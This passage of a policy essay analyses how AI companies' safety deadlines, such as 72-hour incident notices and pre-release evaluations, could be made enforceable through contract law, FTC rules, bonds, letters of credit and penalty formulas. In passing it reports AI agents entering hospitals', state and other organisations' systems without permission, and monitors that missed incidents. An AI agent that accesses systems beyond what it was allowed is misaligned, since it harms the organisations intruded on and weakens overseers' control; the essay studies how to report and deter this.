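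In an older and closer case, a Scottish shipyard agreed to pay £500 for each week it was late in delivering warships to the Spanish navy. A navy earns no profit from its ships, so Spain could not easily show what the delay had cost, but in 1904 the House of Lords enforced the payments. A public health service or a defence ministry could use the same reasoning to claim agreed payments for late safety work. It would have a better chance if the company had its own lawyers when it negotiated the sum, because English courts start from a strong presumption that parties who negotiate with legal advice can judge for themselves what is legitimate.

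Drafting can also keep a clause outside the English rule against penalties, which applies only to a breach of contract. If a contract does not require the company to report within 72 hours, but only to pay £20,000 for each day after that until it reports, a late report is not a breach and the payment can't be a penalty. However, courts look at the substance of a clause as well as its wording, and Australian courts apply their rule even without a breach. The customer also could not ask a court to order the report, because the company had no duty to deliver it on time.

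The penalty rule limits contracts, and a legislature can set a payment by statute without satisfying it.

### Could a safety framework be a binding offer?

In 1891, during an influenza epidemic, the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a device for inhaling carbolic acid fumes. It promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using the ball three times a day for two weeks, and announced that it had deposited £1,000 with the Alliance Bank, "shewing our sincerity in the matter". Louisa Carlill bought one, used it as directed and caught influenza, but the company refused to pay. In December 1892, England's Court of Appeal ruled in her favour in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*.

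An AI company's safety framework is also a promise published to the world. It would have to pass the same tests:

1. **The company meant to be bound.** The bank deposit helped convince the judges that the advertisement was more than sales talk. Safety frameworks usually lack such a sign and often contain the opposite. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, points to a clause in Anthropic's policy of that time, under which the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without them.
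2. **The promise was definite.** The advertisement specified an illness, a course of treatment and a sum. Some AI deadlines are equally precise, but a promise to do "appropriate" testing is not, and the frameworks offer nobody a payment.
3. **Someone could accept it by doing something.** Carlill accepted the offer by using the ball, and did not have to tell the company first. A resident protected by a safety evaluation does nothing at all, and may never have heard of the framework.
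4. **The company got something in return.** Carlill went to the trouble of inhaling the fumes at the company's request, and its sales benefited. An AI company's paying customers also give something, but usually under separate terms of service that may exclude promises made elsewhere.
5. **The offer was still open.** The Restatement lets a company withdraw a public offer by giving the withdrawal as much publicity as the offer had. It protects people who have already begun to do what the offer asked, and hardly anyone has begun to do anything in response to a safety framework.

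A typical framework probably fails the first, third and fourth tests, and often the second. American courts can sometimes enforce a promise without a bargain if someone reasonably relied on it and it would be unjust not to enforce it. That might help a company that bought an AI product because of a particular safety deadline, but it would rarely help the general public.

An AI company that wanted to be bound could make a legally binding offer. It could promise $50,000 to any organisation that registers a security contact and then gets a warning more than 72 hours after the company learns that its agents have entered the organisation's computers. Registering would count as acceptance, and the company would benefit from having a contact to warn. The offer could run for a fixed two years. It would cover organisations with something specific to protect, but not the public, who have nothing to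 register.

### Statements to customers and investors

A company can be liable for misleading people with a public promise, even if the promise isn't a contract. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices, and the FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) says the ban could cover a company that conceals known dangers in its AI systems or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards.

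If a company advertises that it tells customers about every security incident within 72 hours but, according to its records, usually takes 20 days, the FTC would have a strong case against it. The case would be weak if the company had written that it "aims to" tell customers promptly.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order that typically lasts 20 years. Each breach of the order can cost the company more than $50,000, and each day of a continuing breach counts separately. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating it. A broken voluntary deadline could become enforceable in the same way, but only after an investigation and probably a second failure.

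CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. These demands for evidence do not mean that either company has broken the law.

Investors can also sue over misleading statements. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, so American securities law now applies to what it tells public investors about safety. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to mislead them. For most later statements, investors must prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the falsehood caused them a loss.

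Vague promises are much safer for the company here too. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by publishing an ethics code that its chief executive then broke. The court considered the code aspirational because it set out how people should behave without guaranteeing that they would. By contrast, a statement that a company has finished every safety evaluation on time can be checked against the records. Silence is usually safer than either, unless it makes something else the company said misleading.

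Merken and Scarcella explain that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. But the rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and information, so it may not cover an AI agent that breaks into someone else's systems. Any compensation from an investor lawsuit would also go to shareholders, who are rarely the people the deadline was meant to protect.

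Liability for public statements tends to punish the companies that make the clearest promises. A company's lawyers can remove the risk by changing "will" to "may", or by deleting the number of days. Legislators can prevent this by requiring every developer to publish a fixed number of days for each duty, and by making any change to that number apply only to later incidents.

### Bonds, escrow and insurance

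The Smoke Ball company's deposit showed that it had the money, but Carlill still had to sue for her £100. A better arrangement would let someone other than the company release the payment.

With a standby letter of credit, a bank promises to pay a named party when it receives certain documents. Suppose a state requires an AI company to provide one for $10 million, payable to a public monitoring fund:

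1. The company arranges the letter with a bank before it releases a model, and can't cancel it alone.
2. An outside evaluator with access to the company's records finds that it learned of an incident on 1 March and had not reported it by 4 March.
3. The evaluator signs a certificate with the two dates.
4. The fund sends the certificate to the bank, which checks that it is in order and pays the agreed sum.
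5. The company repays the bank. If it thinks the evaluator was wrong, it has to sue to get the money back.

The bank does not investigate whether the report was late, and the company can't stop the payment by disputing it unless there was fraud. This leaves all the discretion to the evaluator, so the company should not be free to choose or dismiss that person.

The alternatives, surety bonds and escrow, pay out less automatically. Under a surety bond, a bonding company pays if the AI company fails to perform, then recovers the money from the AI company. But the bonding company can usually investigate before paying and raise the AI company's defences. In an escrow, a neutral agent holds the cash and pays it out under written instructions. If the two sides disagree, a cautious agent will keep the money until a court decides, unless the instructions make the evaluator's certificate final.

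Insurance is better suited to paying for accidents than to punishing lateness. It can provide far more money than a deposit, but an insured company has less to lose from being careless, and many American states restrict insurance against punitive damages. Insurance can still encourage prompt reporting, because policies normally require companies to notify the insurer of an incident quickly. A company that reports late may lose its cover, which could cost it much more than a fine.

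A private deposit is still subject to the penalty rule. Centuries ago, English creditors used bonds in which debtors promised to pay a large sum if they failed to perform, and courts limited what creditors could recover to their actual loss. The Restatement still limits bonds this way. English courts can also refuse to let a party keep an excessive deposit. The court in *Cavendish* cited a Jamaican land sale in which the seller could not justify keeping a deposit of 25% of the price when the usual deposit was 10%.

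A bond required by statute can be stronger. In the late 1860s, Rhode Island let a railroad company build a line if it gave a $100,000 bond to finish by 1 January 1872. The company went bankrupt without finishing, and its creditors wanted the security back. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), the US Supreme Court let the state keep the full amount without proving any loss. The case is a close parallel for AI because the bond was for the public's benefit and bound a private company that had run out of money.

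The best reason to take the money in advance is that the company might become insolvent. In an American liquidation, a penalty that does not compensate for an actual loss is normally paid after ordinary debts, so a claimant owed a lateness penalty might get nothing. A letter of credit avoids this because the bank pays from its own funds.

### Companies in other countries

A deposit also helps when the company is abroad. Courts have traditionally refused to collect another country's penalties. If Australia fined a company whose assets were all in California, an American court would probably not collect the fine. But if a bank in Sydney had issued a letter of credit for the company, the bank would have to pay.

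Contracts are easier to enforce across borders than fines. The parties can agree to private arbitration, and more than 170 countries have joined a 1958 treaty that requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. But that helps only customers with a contract. To protect everyone else, governments rely mainly on controlling market access. They can require a foreign company to provide a deposit or stop selling in their country. This has much less effect on open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

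### Deadlines that rivals set together

Companies often say they can't accept a burdensome deadline unless their competitors do, but an agreement between competitors can break antitrust law. The White House Accord commits its six signatories to "meet regularly to establish standards". Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that this commitment may raise antitrust concerns. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement.

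A good motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978, a professional society that had banned engineers from competing on price argued before the US Supreme Court that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous and left any exceptions to Congress.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A shared 72-hour limit for incident reports should be fairly safe because it does not restrict what anyone sells. A joint promise to delay new models by 60 days is much riskier because it keeps products off the market. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has argued that safety work does not need to wait for one.

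Companies can avoid most of the antitrust risk of agreeing on a deadline by asking for a law together, since American antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. If Congress set the same deadline for all of them, they would not need to agree on one among themselves.

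## How large should the payment be, and what should set it off?

A payment for lateness can compensate whoever the delay harmed, in which case it should match their loss. If it is also meant to make the company meet its deadlines, it has to exceed what the company gains by being late, even if the delay harmed nobody.

Suppose an AI agent gets into a hospital's computers, and its developer waits ten days to tell the hospital so that it can close a funding round first. The delay adds $300,000 to the hospital's clean-up bill but is worth $2 million to the developer, which would still be $1.7 million better off after compensating the hospital in full. If the delay instead cost the hospital $5 million and saved the developer $50,000 in legal fees, compensation alone would be more than enough to deter it. A developer whose late notice harmed nobody would owe no compensation.

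A guarantee can therefore include a modest daily sum for the organisation that should have been warned and a larger one for a public monitoring fund. The larger payment is safest if set by statute, because the rule against contractual penalties does not apply there.

### When it pays to be on time

Take a company that counts only money. Let S be what it saves by being late, F the payment for lateness, and p the probability that it ends up paying. Being late is worth S and costs pF on average, so the company performs on time when:

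pF > S, which is the same as F > S/p

The developer in the hospital example saves $2 million. If it is certain to pay, anything above $2 million is enough. If it has an even chance of escaping payment, the amount has to exceed $4 million, and if only one late notice in ten is discovered, it has to exceed $20 million. Real companies also care about their reputation and what their own staff think of them, so a smaller sum may sometimes be enough.

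A single payment has a weakness, because once the company owes it, another week of delay costs nothing more. Let A be a fixed sum due as soon as the deadline passes, d the charge for each day after that, s what the company saves each day, and n the number of days. A delay of n days saves sn and costs p(A + dn) on average. If pd is at least as large as s, no delay is worthwhile, however long. If pd is smaller than s, the payment deters only delays shorter than this number of days:

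pA / (s − pd)

If s is $100,000, p is 0.5 and A is $1 million, then with no daily charge the company loses money if it is less than five days late and makes money if it is more than five days late. A daily charge of $150,000 moves the break-even point to 20 days. With a daily charge of $200,000, the company loses money however late it is.

### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is roughly $185 million a day, so California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about eight minutes of revenue.

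A penalty has to exceed what the company saves by delaying, not the company's revenue. Postponing a two-sentence notice may save very little, but other duties cost far more. *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI's search of its old records costs more than $500,000 a day. A company that skipped two days of such a search would save enough to cover a $1 million penalty, and skipping 30 days would save more than $15 million.

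An early launch can be worth even more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new model adds 5% to Anthropic's revenue, or about $9 million a day. Releasing it 20 days before the safety tests finish would bring in $185 million. At the 15% adjusted operating margin Nolan gives for the quarter, the gain after costs would be $28 million, or 28 times California's maximum.

The table compares four ways of setting the payment for two companies, one with Anthropic's revenue and one that earns about $550 million a year, just above the states' threshold for a large developer.

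| Payment | Company earning $185 million a day | Company earning $1.5 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum of $1 million | 8 minutes' revenue | 16 hours' revenue |
| 3% of annual turnover | 11 days' revenue | 11 days' revenue |
| $2 million a day, ten days late | 2.6 hours' revenue | 13 days' revenue |
| 0.2% of a day's revenue for each day, ten days late | 29 minutes' revenue | 29 minutes' revenue |

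A fixed sum is the easiest payment to administer, but it adjusts least well to the company's size. Fines based on turnover adjust better, but the EU's 3% of turnover is a ceiling, and the European Commission has to choose an amount below it and defend that choice in court. The ceiling also lags behind a fast-growing company, because the AI Act uses turnover from the previous financial year. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion, about 13 times its revenue in the same months of 2025. Three percent of the 2026 figure is almost $1 billion, compared with about $77 million for the 2025 figure.

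A fixed daily charge gives an overdue company a reason to finish, but an amount that a large company would barely notice could ruin a smaller one. Setting the charge as a percentage of recent revenue solves this. The percentage still has to be high enough, since 0.2% would deter a late notice much more reliably than an early launch. A private company would also have to file its revenue with the regulator.

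### When the payment becomes a price

A payment that is too small can be worse than none. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay whenever a parent came late. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four introduced no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

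Late arrivals in the six centres averaged 8 a week before the fine, 16 while it applied, and almost 19 after the centres dropped it. In the other four centres, the average gradually fell from 10 to 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine changed what parents knew about the consequences of being late. The contract gave the closing time but no consequence for missing it, so parents who were often late had to worry about something unpleasant, perhaps even losing their child's place. They learned from the fine that the worst outcome was a charge of 10 shekels, less than the price of an hour's babysitting, and dropping the fine did not bring the worry back.

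Gneezy and Rustichini's day-care result comes from one small study of parents, and the fine was low. They accept that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness. In later survey experiments, including one based on the same day-care situation, respondents said that fines would make them comply more, though the surveys didn't test whether they would. A trial with speeding tickets, summarised by the Fines and Fees Justice Center, found that drivers paid on time slightly more often when the ticket stressed the late penalty along with the deadline. The compensation that airlines must pay for late flights under EU rules also made them more punctual.

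Relative to income, the day-care fine was about ten times as large as the $1 million statutory maximum would be for Anthropic. The fine came to about 0.18% of the average monthly salary in Israel, while $1 million is about 0.018% of Anthropic's monthly revenue. If parents could conclude from that fine that lateness was cheap, a company's finance department could conclude the same from the statutory maximum. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It did so without a set charge for late notices, and a low charge could make some of those notices seem less urgent.

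To keep companies from treating the payment as the price of reporting late, the law should hold a harsher penalty in reserve. A statute can state that paying does not end the duty to report, and that a third late notice in a year brings a ban on new releases until an outside evaluator has checked the company's records. The same concern is a reason to avoid contracts that get around the penalty rule by letting a company pay for the option to be late, since they make the payment a price in law as well as in practice.

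### When silence costs less than a late report

But a larger payment can encourage a company to hide an incident, since the company often knows about it before anyone else does. Suppose the charge for a late report is $200,000 a day and a manager finds out that colleagues have sat on an incident for 20 days. Reporting it now would cost the company $4 million, whereas without the late charge it would cost nothing. If the company says nothing, there may be a 10% chance that somebody exposes the incident, and the penalty would then be $3 million, the most New York will allow for a repeat violation. Silence therefore costs $300,000 on average, which is $3.7 million less than reporting, and the difference grows every day.

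The news itself is also costly, since it can bring lawsuits and lose customers. Let L be the charge for a late report, M the penalty for concealment, q the probability that the incident comes out anyway, and D the damage to the company from the news. The company reports when:

L + D < q(M + D), which is the same as M > [L + (1 − q)D] / q

With L at $4 million, D at $5 million and q at 10%, the penalty for concealment has to exceed $85 million. Abolishing the late charge would only lower that threshold to $45 million, because most of the incentive to conceal comes from the news. Raising q to 50% while keeping the late charge would lower it to $13 million.

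Unnamed employees alleged that OpenAI's executives pressed staff to keep quiet in the German wiki case, according to Fortune. If they did, the case fits this pattern. No law imposed a daily charge on OpenAI for reporting the wiki late, so the only obvious motive for silence was to avoid publicity.

#### Charging less for a confession

In the standard economic model, from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), people who report their own violation pay slightly less than they would expect to pay on average by staying silent. This gives them a reason to report and deters violations about as well as before. The authority no longer has to track down those who report, and they face a certain payment instead of the risk of a larger one. For AI incidents, the discount would also have to offset the reputational damage from disclosure, which may be larger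 than any charge the state could waive.

American environmental regulators have used such discounts for decades. If a company finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly, the Environmental Protection Agency can drop the punitive part of the penalty but still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule. Otherwise, a company could miss deadlines whenever it liked, disclose the delay afterwards and keep the savings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes similar protection for AI companies, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that incident reporting may work better with such incentives.

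#### Making exposure more likely

A high penalty for concealment is hard to collect because a company that faces $85 million will dispute every email used as evidence. The penalty works better alongside rewards for employees who report the concealment. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) proposes paying them a share of the sanction, similar to the 10% to 30% that two American financial regulators offer. On $85 million, that would be at least $8.5 million, enough to matter to a well-paid engineer. The high penalty therefore also makes it more likely that someone will report the concealment.

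#### Protecting the early notice

Companies also fear that a notice will become evidence against them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes firms that suppress the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence, and cites evidence from cyber insurance. A law could bar anyone from using the first notice as proof of fault, while keeping the underlying logs available to the courts. The company would then risk little by sending an honest two-sentence notice early.

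EU aviation law combines a duty to report safety events with protection for those who report them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for the EU AI Act. In aviation, the protection mainly helps pilots, controllers and other staff who make honest mistakes, and does not cover wilful misconduct. An AI law should likewise protect engineers who report safety problems without excusing executives who fail to act on those reports.

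### The company that does not look

None of these charges applies to a company that never finds the incident. Even when a company does find it, a deadline that starts at discovery can allow a long delay, as the New South Wales case shows. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got into a state government website in June 2026, and that the company discovered this on 29 September and told the state after a 48-hour review. OpenAI would probably have met a 72-hour deadline, even though it told the state about three months after the event.

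OpenAI was at least searching. A company that counts only money would not. Let C be the cost of a search and h the chance that it finds a reportable incident. Compared with doing nothing, searching costs an extra:

C + h(1 − q)D

This is always positive and doesn't depend on the charge for a late report, so raising that charge cannot make a search worthwhile. With C at $15 million, h at 50%, and q and D as before, the company saves $17.25 million by not looking. The formula leaves out the company's interest in finding faults before they cause something worse, which is presumably one reason OpenAI is paying for its review. But that interest varies between companies, and a legislature can't rely on it.

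A duty to search needs a separate charge, set above what the company saves by skipping the search. This charge is relatively easy to enforce because the regulator can see whether a signed search record has arrived. It is harder to tell whether the search was any good. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases, and that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. An outside evaluator should therefore test the search by planting a few known incidents and counting how many it finds.

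Companies might accept this more readily than legislators expect. OpenAI has called for California to require monitoring of frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Such a rule would impose the cost of monitoring on its rivals too.

A search can find only what is in the records. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face attack. If there is no penalty for losing logs, a company with something to hide has a reason to lose them. Under a guarantee, gaps in the records should therefore count against whoever was required to keep them.

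### Two illustrative guarantees

The table sets out one guarantee for incident notices and one for evaluations before a release. The designs, sums and time limits are all illustrative.

| Part | Incident notice | Evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The developer tells the affected organisation and a state office what happened, when, and whom to call | The developer gives an outside evaluator full access and keeps the model off the market during testing |
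| Trigger | An employee sees a record showing that an agent entered files or systems without permission, or that someone copied model weights without permission | The evaluator confirms in writing that it has full access |
| Time limit | 24 hours | No release before day 20; after that, release once the evaluator reports acceptable results, or on day 45 under restrictions written in advance |
| Evidence | The time stamp on the notice, and a log of alerts that the developer keeps for two years; if records are missing, the clock starts on the day of the event | The evaluator's confirmation and report, and the public launch date |
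| Excuses | A written police request to wait, with an end date; a failure of the state's inbox | A regulator's order to release sooner, for example to replace a faulty model |
| Payment | For each day late, up to 30 days: $20,000 to each affected organisation, and 0.2% of the developer's average daily revenue | For each day on sale too early: 150% of the model's revenue, or 5% of the developer's if that is more |
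| Charge for concealment | One day's average revenue, in place of the 0.2%, if someone else exposes an incident the developer has known about for more than 30 days | None, because a launch is public |
| Recipient | Affected organisations and a public monitoring fund | The monitoring fund |
| Appeal | The developer pays within ten working days, then has 30 days to appeal to an independent panel | The same; the panel can also rule on access within three working days, before a launch |
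| Judgment that remains | What the record showed, and whether the agent had permission | Whether access was full, whether the results are acceptable, and whether the testing was good enough |

The incident guarantee also needs the 30-day duty to search test records, with a signed record of each search, and the legal protection for first notices.

The late charge stops growing after 30 days so that a developer that has long concealed an incident can still afford to report it. For a developer earning $100 million a day, a notice that is 30 days late costs $6.6 million if one organisation is affected, while concealment costs $100 million if it is exposed. If the news does $5 million of damage to the developer, reporting late is cheaper than continued concealment as long as the chance of exposure is above about 11%. For a developer that can still report on time, reporting is cheaper if the chance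 is above about 5%. At lower chances, concealment is cheaper, and the state would have to spend more on detection or raise the charge for concealment.

The evaluation payment is much larger because an early launch is worth much more. Because a launch is public, the developer is nearly certain to pay, and setting the payment at 150% of revenue makes up for the cases it wins. The 5% minimum applies to models that earn no direct revenue, such as open-weight ones. The evaluator pays no penalty for being late, so it has no reason to rush.

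#### An intrusion at a hospital

A developer earning $100 million a day runs an agent that enters a hospital's server in April 2027. At 10:00 on Monday 3 May, an engineer sees the hospital's files in a log. The notice is due by 10:00 on Tuesday.

If the developer searched the test records on time and sends the notice at 08:00 on Tuesday, it owes nothing, even though the intrusion happened weeks earlier. If its lawyers hold the notice until 09:00 on Friday 14 May, it is nine days and 23 hours late, which counts as ten days. The hospital then receives $200,000 and the fund $2 million. The state office can work this out from two time stamps alone.

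In the disputed version, an analyst opens an automated alert at 10:00 on 3 May and marks it as harmless test traffic. At noon on 20 May, a colleague realises that the hospital is real, and the developer sends the notice at 09:00 the next day. The developer counts from 20 May and considers itself on time, but the state office counts from 3 May, which makes the notice 17 days late. The office bills the developer $340,000, payable to the hospital, and $3.4 million, payable to the fund.

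The developer pays and appeals. The panel has to decide what the alert showed. If it showed the hospital's address and file names, the time limit started running on 3 May, however the analyst interpreted them. If it showed only an error code, the developer gets its money back with interest, and the fund covers the hospital's share, which the hospital keeps. The panel doesn't have to decide whether the analyst was careless, which would be much harder to establish.

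#### A launch before the tests are finished

The same developer plans to release a model that will earn $5 million a day. The evaluator confirms full access on 1 June 2027 and reports acceptable results on 1 July. If the developer launches that day, it owes nothing. If it launches on 25 June instead, six days too early, it owes the fund $45 million.

Now suppose the evaluator refuses to confirm access on 1 June because the developer has not supplied a version of the model without the training to refuse dangerous requests. The developer supplies that version on 11 June, and the evaluator reports on 25 June. The developer insists that the 20-day period began on 1 June and launches on 28 June. Counting from 11 June, the earliest permitted launch date was 1 July, so the developer owes $22.5 million for launching three days early.

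The evaluator's written confirmation starts the clock, so the developer wins its appeal only if the evaluator had no good reason to withhold it. A list of what full access includes, agreed before testing begins, would settle most such arguments. The developer could also have asked the panel for a ruling in early June, when it would have lost a few days instead of $22.5 million.

The panel would find it much harder to deal with an evaluator that had full access, used its 20 days and tested badly. The panel could check whether the evaluator followed its own plan, but deciding whether the plan was good enough would require other experts, and they might disagree.
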